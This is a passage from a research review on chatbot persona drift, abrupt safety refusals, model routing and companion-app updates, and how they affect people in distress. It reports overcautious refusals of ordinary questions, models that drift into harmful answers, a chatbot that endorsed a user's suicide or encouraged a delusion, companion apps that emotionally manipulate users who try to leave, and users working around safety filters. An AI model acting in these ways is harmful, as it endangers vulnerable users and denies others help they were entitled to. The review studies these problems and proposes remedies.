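The researchers prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it writes. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which they call the Assistant Axis. The further a reply's activations lie along it, the more the model is behaving as it does by default.

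Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each subject. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI. This happened with all three tested models, whichever of the three other models played the user. None of the simulated users was trying to trick the model out of character.

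As in SIM-VAIL, the latest message mattered most. Its content explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature tended to pull it away from its assistant character, while requests for practical help kept it in character. In one conversation, a user made Qwen play a criminal and then gradually brought it back to its assistant character by asking a series of ordinary questions. Drift of this kind can be reversed, which gives some support to Adler's suggestion of replacing long chats with new ones.

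In another test, the researchers gave Qwen a role and then asked it a harmful question. The further the role had taken it from the assistant character, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But leaving the assistant character doesn't always cause harm. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, and Qwen gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

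### Holding a model in character

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used a method they call activation capping. At each step, it adjusts the activations h as follows:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction of the axis (taken to have length 1), h·v is the model's current position on that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the model is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v, which moves the model back to 5. The researchers set τ at about the typical position of the model's ordinary replies and applied the cap in some of the middle and later layers of Qwen and Llama.

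Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to trick a model into playing a harmful character. It did not reduce overall performance on four standard tests, one of which measures emotional intelligence. The evidence on emotional conversations is much more limited and consists of a few case studies.

In one conversation, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from everyone else. Qwen promised to be with the user forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide. With capping, it still offered support but encouraged contact with other people. In another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised serious distress. In a third, Qwen told a user with worried relatives, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped version was more cautious.

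A weakness of these comparisons is that the researchers replayed the same user messages whatever the capped model said, so the user never reacted to the better replies. A real person might have calmed down sooner, or been annoyed and left. Lu and colleagues also don't claim that the capped replies were the best way to respond to someone at risk. Their models were smaller than the leading chatbots, and nobody has shown that the same axis controls drift in ChatGPT.

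Capping keeps a model close to its default character, so the result can only be as good as that character. Lu and colleagues recognise this, and treat building a good character and keeping the model in it as separate problems. Capping may also do nothing for the withdrawal that Chu and colleagues found. Setting boundaries and suggesting a professional are what a cautious assistant does, so GPT-4.1 may have stayed as close to its default or moved closer. If so, a cap that acts only when a model falls below τ wouldn't respond. Outside researchers can't check whether GPT-4.1 moved, because the method needs access to a model's internal workings.

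### From a worse reply to a worse outcome

It is reasonably clear from these studies that testing a chatbot on its first reply tells you too little about its tenth, especially when the user is distressed. It is much less clear how many people drift has hurt. That depends on three things:

people harmed = vulnerable users who reach the point where replies get worse × chance of a bad reply there × chance that it hurts them

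SIM-VAIL and the assistant-axis study mainly address the middle term, and only under artificial conditions. Neither followed real users. OpenAI says short exchanges are common but doesn't say how many conversations become long. An average could also mislead, because people in distress may be the ones who have the longest conversations.

The last term is the hardest to estimate. SIM-VAIL's simulated users had instructions to keep pushing, and they had nobody else to turn to. A real person might dismiss a bad reply and call a relative, or might believe it completely. Chu and colleagues didn't track whether their users got worse.

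Harm would be especially easy to miss if a chatbot withdrew from a user, because the transcript would contain no dangerous answer for a family or a court to find. The transcript would only get shorter if, for example, the chatbot stopped asking a lonely woman how she is and she stopped telling it.

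## Whether sudden refusals and mid-conversation model switches harm people in distress

GPT-4.1 withdrew from distressed users gradually over four weeks, but a content limit can make a chatbot withdraw in a single reply. Suppose a woman has spent forty minutes telling a chatbot about her divorce, and it has answered every message warmly. She then writes that she can't see the point of going on. A classifier flags the message, and she gets a fixed reply saying that the chatbot can't discuss this and giving a crisis line number.

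An auditor might find nothing inconsistent here. If the chatbot replies this way to everyone who discloses suicidal thoughts, its response policy, π(a|s), is the same as before, and only s, what she disclosed, has changed. But a limit can also react to wording. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed a man who told a chatbot that one drink now makes him tired, though it didn't when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. If he had talked about getting older without mentioning alcohol, he would probably have got an ordinary reply. A content limit seems to have caused this failure of behavioural consistency.

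### Abrupt refusal secondary harm

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) call the damage such a change might do "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They define it as psychological harm caused when a chatbot abruptly ends an emotionally charged conversation for safety reasons, especially without any transition. The harm is secondary because it comes from the safety measure rather than the problem that brought the person to the chatbot.

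Ni and Yang suggest that the harm from a sudden refusal develops in stages. Someone discloses something painful, and the chatbot's attentive replies make it feel safe to disclose more. The person starts to treat the chatbot as a partner who understands them. Then the chatbot refuses, often when they most need a steady response. They may take this as rejection, feel ashamed, and become less willing to seek help from a chatbot or a person. Ni and Yang accept that a chatbot isn't a therapist, but they compare the refusal to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which is considered abandonment in professional ethics.

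Ni and Yang's paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Its main example is one anonymous post on the social network RedNote, by a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" until a safety warning interrupted the conversation. People who trigger refusals are often already in distress, so if they feel worse afterwards, that doesn't prove the refusal was the cause. Ni and Yang say future research has to separate the effect of the refusal from the distress that came before it.

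### The Compassionate Completion Standard

Their proposed alternative, the Compassionate Completion Standard, keeps the limit but changes how the chatbot reaches it:

1. When someone begins to seek emotional support, the chatbot explains that it is an AI with safety rules and promises to say so if one comes into play.
2. If a message looks risky, the chatbot flags it internally but doesn't stop. It suggests slowing down.
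3. It acknowledges the person's feelings.
4. It explains in plain language that a safety rule may limit the topic, and asks how that feels to hear.
5. It offers two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, a message to someone the person trusts or a planned call to a helpline. It also asks what would make reaching out easier.
6. It responds to strong feelings in a steady, caring tone that doesn't sound scripted.
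7. It says that the limit comes from its own design and not from anything the person did.
8. It works out the next step with them, such as what to say on the call.
9. It checks whether the plan suits them and changes it if not.
10. It sums up what they have done and explains how the conversation can resume later.

A company could adopt these ten steps without loosening its content limits, because none of them requires the chatbot to give out dangerous information. But the steps could take many messages, and Ni and Yang warn that the process might prolong high-risk conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. The last step invites the user back, which could be a mistake for someone who already depends on the chatbot. Ni and Yang call the standard a design hypothesis and want it tested in randomised trials.

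### What users and clinicians said about refusals

Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, all in the United States. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users had encountered a refusal while seeking support.

In the survey, users and professionals rated the psychological effect of refusals that the researchers had found in news reports and on Reddit. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as neutral, users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) more favourably than the short-term ones (3.49). These averages suggest mild harm at most, even though people tend to post their bad experiences online. But individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations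 of 1.70 for professionals and 1.92 for users, and the average could be near neutral even if a refusal would hurt a few people badly.

In interviews, one man said he had come to see ChatGPT as a friend, and when it wouldn't continue he felt he was losing one. A disabled woman said her first refusals made her feel ashamed. Yet she preferred a hard refusal, in which the chatbot plainly says it can't help, to a soft one that steers the conversation elsewhere, because she at least knew that something she had said had triggered the hard refusal.

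The users disagreed about referrals. The same woman was afraid to call 988 because the police might come to her door. The man who had mentioned alcohol felt "infantilized" because he already knew that doctors existed. The man who felt he was losing a friend lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. He later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened sooner.

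The professionals understood why refusals hurt. One said that someone given only a crisis number might feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". The professionals still generally supported referral, because they thought a chatbot's output was too unpredictable to rely on in a crisis. One said that her own clients get upset when she has to act on their suicidal intent, but that she can hope to repair the relationship afterwards, which she doubted a chatbot could do.

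Users and professionals both wanted the chatbot to explain its limits before anyone relies on it, ask what a person means before refusing, and judge how serious the risk is. If it did refuse, users wanted it to say the refusal was due to its own limits and to stay in the conversation. One user suggested a "listening mode" in which people could keep writing. Both groups wanted referrals that fit the person's circumstances, and some professionals suggested offering a choice of services and checking later whether the person had called.

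Much of this matches the Compassionate Completion Standard, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tang and colleagues showed the interviewees six design recommendations drawn from the survey, which may have shaped their answers. Six users can also describe how a refusal might hurt someone, but they are too few to estimate how often that happens.

### Whether referrals put people off seeking help

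A more serious charge is that scripted referrals make people less likely to seek help from anyone. Chu and colleagues repeat this claim, and their source seems to be *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that a chatbot which refuses to engage beyond a standard referral may reduce people's motivation to seek further help, and gives the hypothetical example of a teenager who opens up for the first time and feels dismissed. The argument is plausible, but the paper is a perspective article with no experiment or effect sizes.

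Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to behave more like community helpers, such as teachers and religious leaders trained to spot a crisis, calm the person and connect them to help. Such a chatbot would ask directly about risk, keep talking during the referral and perhaps help someone practise a call to a crisis line. It would still recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected. Some of the researchers have worked for Microsoft, and two work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention.

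Surveys suggest that people differ on whether they want referrals. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), cited by Kaveladze and colleagues, surveyed American adults who had used a chatbot in a mental-health crisis. Most wanted as much help as possible, including referrals. But *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had used AI for emotional support and found that the more acute their problems were, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis. So the people in most danger may like referrals least. That doesn't show that referrals harm them, because suicidal people often turn away from any kind of help, a pattern psychologists call help negation.

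The most common reason people gave Varadarajan for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden others. Responding with only a helpline number doesn't address that worry.

People will often turn a referral down, so what the chatbot does next matters. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then kept refusing outside help until the chatbot stopped suggesting it or had been refused ten times. The chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply in 99.7% of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at the first refusal, continuing through an average of 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94.

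The table shows what five of the chatbots did in their replies to those refusals.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about the user's safety | Offered to keep talking | Asked what stood in the way of getting help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 96.7% | 11.0% | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 1.6% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 0.8% |
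| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Gemini behaved most like the chatbot that ends the conversation, repeating the referral and almost never offering to keep talking. Claude Opus 5.5 kept talking and asked about safety but rarely mentioned anyone else who could help. GPT-5.6 Luna usually referred people to help and stayed in the conversation, so a company doesn't have to choose between the two. Hardly any replies asked why the person didn't want help, though asking is the obvious way to find out whether someone is afraid of the police or of being a burden.

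Chatbots that gave up on referrals sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Nepal and colleagues compared two versions of five model lines, and the newer version gave up sooner in all five, though the change was tiny for both Claude lines. The researchers tested the models without the extra safety layers of consumer apps, and no real person received the replies. They say nobody has tested which way of continuing best helps people seek care.

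A chatbot can also discourage further conversation without refusing anything. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, had 43 therapists and trainees play clients who revealed one risk factor for suicide in each of seven messages. The open model they tested, OLMo-2-32b, nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, so a check for those two things would have passed most of its replies. Yet the researchers estimated that it was only 16% as likely to invite further discussion after seven messages as after the first.

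### Switching models in the middle of a conversation

Safety routing can be similarly jarring, even without a refusal. OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, "regardless of which model a person first selected". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that on 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote on X that the system might "switch mid-chat" to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation involved "sensitive and emotional topics". Such topics go far beyond suicidal crises and could include a widower's memories of his wife.

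The switching became part of the wider dispute over keeping GPT-4o. Users had chosen a model, but OpenAI could override their choice. Wu also points out that people have to work out from the replies whether something has changed. One woman told Tang and colleagues that she used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide. She was discussing a prayer with it when, in her words, "the safety model pops up". It told her it couldn't break curses, which she hadn't asked it to do, and she found such replies insulting. It isn't clear whether ChatGPT had switched models, which seems to support Wu's point.

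Mistakes like this are hard to avoid when a company is screening for something rare. Suppose a router catches 95% of people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, 100,000 weekly users would include 150 people with such signs. The router would switch about 142 of them, along with about 998 others, so about seven in eight of the people it switched would show no such signs. Some of the 998 might benefit from a more careful model anyway, but for others the chatbot's tone would just become colder while they were talking about a prayer.

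None of this shows that switching harms people in distress. A man whose chatbot has spent weeks agreeing that his neighbours are sending him signals may need a different model, even if he hates the change. To find out whether switching causes harm, researchers would have to compare people whose model was switched mid-conversation with similar people who kept the same model.

### Why an abrupt refusal may still be safer

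An abrupt refusal may leave someone feeling rejected, but that feeling may pass within a week. If such refusals prevent even a few deaths by withholding dangerous instructions, they could be justified even if they hurt many people's feelings.

A chatbot that replies with a fixed sentence also can't make the mistake Grok and Llama made in their longer replies, which gave a brief warning and then detailed instructions. A chatbot that is freer to keep talking has more chances to make that mistake, especially late in a conversation.

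Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes Sophie would have confided in someone if she hadn't had ChatGPT. If her mother is right, a chatbot that stays warm and available can do harm by making people less likely to confide in others, and a refusal might lead someone to phone a friend. But it might also lead them to another chatbot. One user Tang and colleagues interviewed responded to ChatGPT's refusals by trying Gemini.

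Personal accounts can't settle whether sudden refusals and mid-conversation model switches harm people in distress. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) describes online testimonials from people who say ChatGPT saved their lives, as well as harmful replies revealed in lawsuits. Only people who survived can write such testimonials.

### The same limit in two replies

A chatbot can withhold dangerous information and keep talking about everything else, though much of the dispute assumes that it must either refuse or help. For example, if a man who has been telling a chatbot about losing his job says he wants to die and asks for information that could help him do it, the chatbot can withhold that information and continue the conversation.

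A hard refusal might read: "I can't help with that. If you are in crisis, call or text 988."

A chatbot could refuse and still stay engaged by replying, "I won't give you anything that could help you hurt yourself. I'm glad you told me how bad tonight is. Are you in immediate danger? You can call or text 988 now, or we can work out who could come and be with you."

The second reply gives the man no more dangerous information than the first, and both include the crisis line. If he answers that he doesn't want to bother anyone, the first chatbot can only repeat itself, while the second can ask who he is worried about bothering and whether he would want that person to call him if their positions were reversed. It can then help him write a two-line text to his brother.

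The second approach is harder to carry out. The chatbot has to keep the limit through every later message and keep trying to bring in another person, or the man may talk to it until morning. A company could reduce the risk of the chatbot breaking the limit by fixing the opening sentence in advance and checking each later reply before he sees it. The risk that he talks only to the chatbot is harder to control, because a chatbot that is good at comforting him may make his brother seem less necessary.

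### Which outcomes would decide between them

*Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research and called for studies that follow people up to see how chatbot replies affect them. *Considering patient safety in autonomous e-mental health systems* is a partial model for such studies. It compared three ways for a virtual agent to refer people to human care, but its participants only imagined having a sleeping problem, which is very different from being in a suicidal crisis.

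A useful trial would randomly assign users to one of the two replies above. Both would withhold the dangerous information, so the trial wouldn't expose anyone to it. The main outcome would be whether people contacted a friend, relative, clinician or crisis service within a week. Researchers would also need to record self-harm and suicide attempts, how people felt soon after the reply, whether they moved to another chatbot, and whether they hid their distress the next time. Chat logs alone wouldn't be enough, because someone who stops replying may have called a relative or given up.

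Suicide attempts matter most but are the hardest outcome to study. If 10% of people contacted someone after a hard refusal and 13% did after an engaged reply, a trial would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the engaged reply reduced attempts from 0.5% to 0.4%, it would need about 70,000 in each group. A university would struggle to recruit that many people in crisis, but OpenAI probably has more than a million such users a week.

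If the engaged reply led more people to contact someone without producing more dangerous replies or more self-harm, the hard refusal would be difficult to defend. If people contacted others less because the chatbot gave them enough company, Rottenberg's mother would have been right to worry, and the refusal might be better even though people disliked it. The answer could differ between users, so researchers should report the trial's results separately for those who have someone to call and those who don't.

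## What users suffer when an update changes a chatbot they rely on

An update can change how a chatbot responds in every later conversation, whereas a refusal or a model switch may spoil only one. A user who dislikes the change can't get the old behaviour back by opening a new chat. If the company made the change for safety, it may have good reason not to restore it.

### Replika's update of February 2023

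On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the companion app gave minors access to sexually inappropriate content. Luka, the app's parent company, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened next. Luka tightened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role play, a paid feature, worldwide. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Luka gave no warning, and users didn't know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote that they were "in crisis", and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Even users of the free version, which never included erotic role play, complained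 that their companion's personality had changed.

On 24 March, seven weeks later, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to the older version. Italy fined the company €5 million in 2025, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*.

The update was a content limit meant to address the regulator's worry about minors, but adults in other countries lost the feature too. Age checks alone would have been a narrower remedy. However, they make mistakes, and a company facing a large fine within weeks might not want to depend on them.

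Familiar behaviour wasn't always safe. Scientific American describes an analysis of posts about an earlier version of Replika. Many users praised its support, but one had asked whether it would be a good thing if they killed themselves, and Replika replied that it would.

### Mourning or disappointment

An angry customer and a bereaved person can write very similar posts, so De Freitas and colleagues tried to tell the two kinds of writer apart. They first surveyed 101 Replika users from Reddit, who rated their companion as closer, more supportive and more satisfying than a close friend. Only a close family member ranked higher. These users felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so they may be more withdrawn than most people.

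In a second survey, 120 users imagined losing various things forever. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than a favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). Replika stood out for this expected mourning rather than for expected disappointment, which was almost the same as for a favourite app (about 75 for each). But these were predictions, and people often misjudge how they will feel.

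The researchers then ran an experiment in which 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. Some read that their companion was the same as before, while others read that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version. The table shows their average mourning scores.

| Imagined update | No way back | Old version available |
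|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to restore the earlier version reduced mourning by about 12 points when the companion had turned cold, but didn't eliminate it. It also raised mourning by about 8 points when nothing had changed, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden difference. Offering to undo every minor update might therefore worry people for no reason.

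De Freitas and colleagues attribute the mourning to what they call identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. Participants whose companion turned cold reported more identity discontinuity, which statistically accounted for about 31 points of their extra mourning. However, the researchers asked about identity and mourning on the same page, so both answers may simply reflect how much people disliked the update. They also departed from the statistical model they had registered in advance.

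Improvements can cause mourning too. In another experiment, 302 users imagined that their companion stayed the same, got better at understanding language, or became able to talk to more than 8,000 other people at once and be in love with over 600 of them. Average mourning scores were 13.9, 21.4 and 40.0 respectively. Better language skills did little harm, and users seem to mind a change most when it affects what the companion appears to feel about them.

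### Posts about Replika and GPT-5

These experiments can show only that an imagined update causes distress. To study a real one, De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts about Replika from January and February 2023. After the update, daily posts rose from 93 to 374, and daily negative posts from 23 to 141. There was no comparable rise in the same months of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023. The share of negative posts stayed above its old level for nearly a month.

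Posts containing phrases about poor mental health rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321, so some of the anger was about money. The researchers judged that 65 of 100 posts labelled as sad by software did express sadness, and that 40 linked it to users losing their Replika altogether.

In *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026, De Freitas and colleagues extended this work to a second case, OpenAI's release of GPT-5 and withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025. Harvard Gazette reports that they examined 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after the two updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Of the posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words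 such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The daily numbers in the researchers' earlier Replika paper imply that negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%, about half the increase in their later study. The two studies probably selected or classified posts differently. The share of negative posts rose in both, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

The share of posts that are negative can also rise without more people becoming unhappy. Suppose 100 people each post once a day and 20 of them are unhappy, so 20% of posts are negative. If an update leads those 20 to post two and a half times a day, they write 50 of the 130 daily posts, and the negative share rises to 38%. Posting about Replika quadrupled after the update, so more frequent posting by users who were already unhappy may explain part of the rise in the negative share.

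The people who post are also unusual. De Freitas told Harvard Gazette that they may have fewer friends offline, and that he expects the average user to react in the same way but less strongly. His team analysed the wording of posts without diagnosing anyone, and the 30-day window can't show whether anyone was still unwell in the summer. The posts would also miss most of the benefit, because a 13-year-old who no longer received sexual messages from Replika had little reason to say so on Reddit.

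### A grief that other people don't recognise

Posts reveal little about what losing a companion is like over several months. Hollis (2026) followed one Replika user from May to October 2025 in *Tinged with Heartbreak*, a case study presented at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. The user, Andrea, is a middle-aged autistic businesswoman who described her companion, Xander, as her first real friend "in decades". They communicated in writing, which she preferred, and with Xander she could drop the social manner she kept up at work.

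An update then changed Xander's way of speaking, gender, memories and relationship status, and a reset left only the name. Andrea refused to delete what remained and kept paying for subscriptions while trying to get the money back. She tried prompts that other users recommended, then ChatGPT, Gemini and another companion app, but said she couldn't connect with an AI the same way again.

Hollis calls this "digitally disenfranchised grief", meaning that other people don't treat the loss as real. Andrea tried not to cry in front of her husband, and even her therapist, a grief specialist, acknowledged the loss only some of the time. If a friend had died, she would probably have had a funeral and some sympathy. Hollis didn't independently verify Andrea's account, and one case can't show how common such grief is, but it suggests why someone might get little help with it.

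Banks (2024) put open-ended questions to 58 users of the companion app Soulmate around the time it shut down in 2023. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them described the loss as a death, literally or as a metaphor, and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Some users held digital funerals.

Soulmate users at least knew that the service had ended. Andrea still had an app with Xander's name on it.

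### Why some users keep trying to repair the chatbot

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) centres on this kind of uncertainty. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab, collected 307,717 readable posts from five Reddit communities about AI companions. A language model picked out 86,551 that might discuss the end or disruption of a relationship with a chatbot. That number is probably too high, because the researchers found such discussion in only 10% of a random sample, which would be about 31,000 of the full collection. They read batches of the selected posts closely, grouping and regrouping them by theme, and stopped after about 800, when new posts no longer added anything.

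Many users saw their companion as separate from the company's software. One wrote that "they" were tearing her companion apart, as if the company were attacking a third person. Users who blamed the company often believed that the companion was intact but trapped behind a safety filter, so they tried to rescue it by reloading old conversations, moving it to another service or looking for ways around the filter. One user knew that the revived companion would "glitch, and die again", and described being addicted to a "cyclical sequence of pain".

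People who thought the change was permanent were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who had ended it themselves, sometimes because they felt too dependent, seemed to reach a resolution most easily.

These patterns come from what people chose to post. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that somebody asking for a technical fix is bound to sound more hopeful than somebody writing a farewell. People who leave by choice may also have been readier to leave already. But the findings raise a problem for companies that tighten a content limit, because users who see the limit as confining a friend may work hard to break it.

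### Comparing 30 disruptions

The change itself, the way the company made it, and how much people already depended on the chatbot could each explain the distress. Single cases can't separate these explanations. For example, Luka removed an intimate feature from Replika without warning, when users already felt closer to the chatbot than to their friends.

Do and colleagues collected 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended users' companionship with a chatbot, and sorted them by four yes-or-no risk factors. For 19 of the events, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. Software estimated how many expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and scored them for language of grief. They also used communities about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant,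 Alexa, to allow for wider trends.

The model estimates the jump in distress on the day of each change. Leaving aside whatever is peculiar to one event:

jump = baseline + γ₁R + γ₂V + γ₃C + γ₄T

R is 1 if the change removed or restricted something the relationship depended on, and V is 1 if the change directly affected a vulnerable group, such as children. C is 1 if the company gave no adequate notice, and T is 1 if it gave no practical help with the change. Each γ measures how much larger the jump is when its factor is present and the other three stay the same.

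Do and colleagues found that, on average, anxiety, stress and suicidal expression rose immediately after a chatbot changed, as did the emotional intensity of grief language. The most consistent effect came from changes that took away something the user's relationship with the chatbot depended on, which were followed by larger jumps in suicidal expression, loneliness, stress and depression. Reactions were also worse on several measures when users lacked practical help. Their summary of the results doesn't single out a lack of notice.

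Nineteen events are very few for separating four factors, and the sample leans towards bad outcomes. Do and colleagues included an event only if users lost the companion or the service completely, or if it had provoked a documented negative reaction. So their results can't show how people respond to an ordinary update. The software may also misclassify posts, and no one checked on the people who wrote them. For example, it may label "she died and I can't go on" as suicidal when the writer is describing a chatbot, or as not suicidal when the writer is in danger.

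### If the change itself causes the distress

If this explanation is right, companies should change as little as possible of what users recognise. De Freitas recommends that they minimise updates that alter a chatbot's warmth. In the 2024 paper, he and his colleagues also suggest that companies test, before releasing an update, whether users still feel they are talking to the same companion.

Sometimes, however, the warmth itself needs to change. ChatGPT was warm towards Allan Brooks for about three weeks while it encouraged his delusion. A company in that position has to work out which part of the behaviour is harmful and change only that. A chatbot can disagree with a false belief without changing its tone of voice or losing its memory, and it is hard to think of a safety measure that would require changing a companion's gender, as happened to Xander.

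Luka could have enforced the same content limit while keeping the companion affectionate. "Let's change the subject" is a cold answer to someone who thinks of the chatbot as a spouse. The companion could have said that the company no longer allowed sexual role play, that the user had done nothing wrong, and that it would still like to hear about their day.

It is unclear how much this would help, because some people valued the role play most. Five changes narrowed what a chatbot could discuss, and Do and colleagues class all of them as disrupting the relationship, even though users could still talk to the same companion.

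*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on interviews, a survey and Reddit discussions, describes users writing instructions to try to restore a companion's earlier behaviour after a model update. A company could support this for tone and style without letting users change its safety rules.

### If the way the company makes it causes the distress

Do and colleagues found that users received adequate notice in only 10 of the 30 events and practical help in 8. All five changes that narrowed what a chatbot could discuss were made for safety or compliance, and none came with adequate notice. Content limits and stability therefore conflict more in practice than they have to.

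In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, and the warning helped strongly attached users most. This is the best evidence for giving users notice, though real closures suggest that warnings have limits.

| Event | What users lost | Notice | Practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic role play | None | None at first, then a return to the older version for some |
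| Soulmate, 2023 | The whole service | About a week | None |
| Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten | The company's cloud service | Yes | Software meant to keep its basic functions working |

Soulmate's users had a week's notice of its shutdown and still described it as a death. Do and colleagues count Moxie's notice as adequate, yet they cite a study of its families that describes the shutdown as abrupt and emotionally hard on them. A few days' warning may meet a researcher's standard for notice without giving a child enough time to get used to the coming loss.

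Hollis goes much further and proposes perhaps 30 days' notice before a substantial personality change, the option to keep an older version, records that users can take with them, and directions to grief support. The MIT researchers want companies to state plainly what is ending and whether it is permanent. According to a summary on OpenAI's forum, *[Paper] What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, they also recommend advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode", readable copies of chats and clearer explanations of how companions work. No California law requires any such notice.

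Thirty days is a long time to leave a dangerous fault in place. If a chatbot is encouraging a teenager to hurt himself, the company should stop it the same day and explain afterwards. But most of what Andrea lost wasn't dangerous. A company could fix dangerous behaviour at once and give notice of other changes, as long as it could make them separately.

In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the option to return to the old version reduced mourning, while Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought the loss was reversible got stuck trying to reverse it. These findings are compatible if people get stuck because their hope is false. The experiment offered a return that would work, whereas users who reload old conversations into a new model may never get their companion back. So a company should either restore the old version, giving an end date if access is temporary, or say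 clearly that it is gone. It shouldn't restore a version it withdrew for hurting people, however much they miss it.

### If dependence causes the distress

An update might also reveal that users already depended on the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that the worst reactions to the Replika and GPT-5 updates were concentrated among users who described losing an attachment figure, someone they turned to for comfort and security. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to any human except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. Replika's update also produced stronger signs of loss. This fits the idea that dependence affects how much users suffer, but OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance and Luka, Replika's maker, had said nothing, so the difference in warning could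 explain some of the difference in reactions.

Some heavy users may be getting worse even when their chatbot stays the same. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 Replika users' Reddit posts in the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app. Signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased in their posts relative to those of similar people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions. Both results could partly reflect who turns to a chatbot and when. For example, a man who installs Replika in the month his marriage ends might have become lonelier anyway.

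If dependence is the main cause, keeping the chatbot stable only postpones the distress, because every service closes eventually. Companies would do more good by reducing dependence years earlier, but some encourage it. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" He argues that such messages make people feel responsible for the chatbot as well as comforted by it. This might help explain the rescue attempts in the MIT study, because someone who has looked after a companion for months may feel that giving up on it is abandonment. Companies could remove these messages without taking away anything users need.

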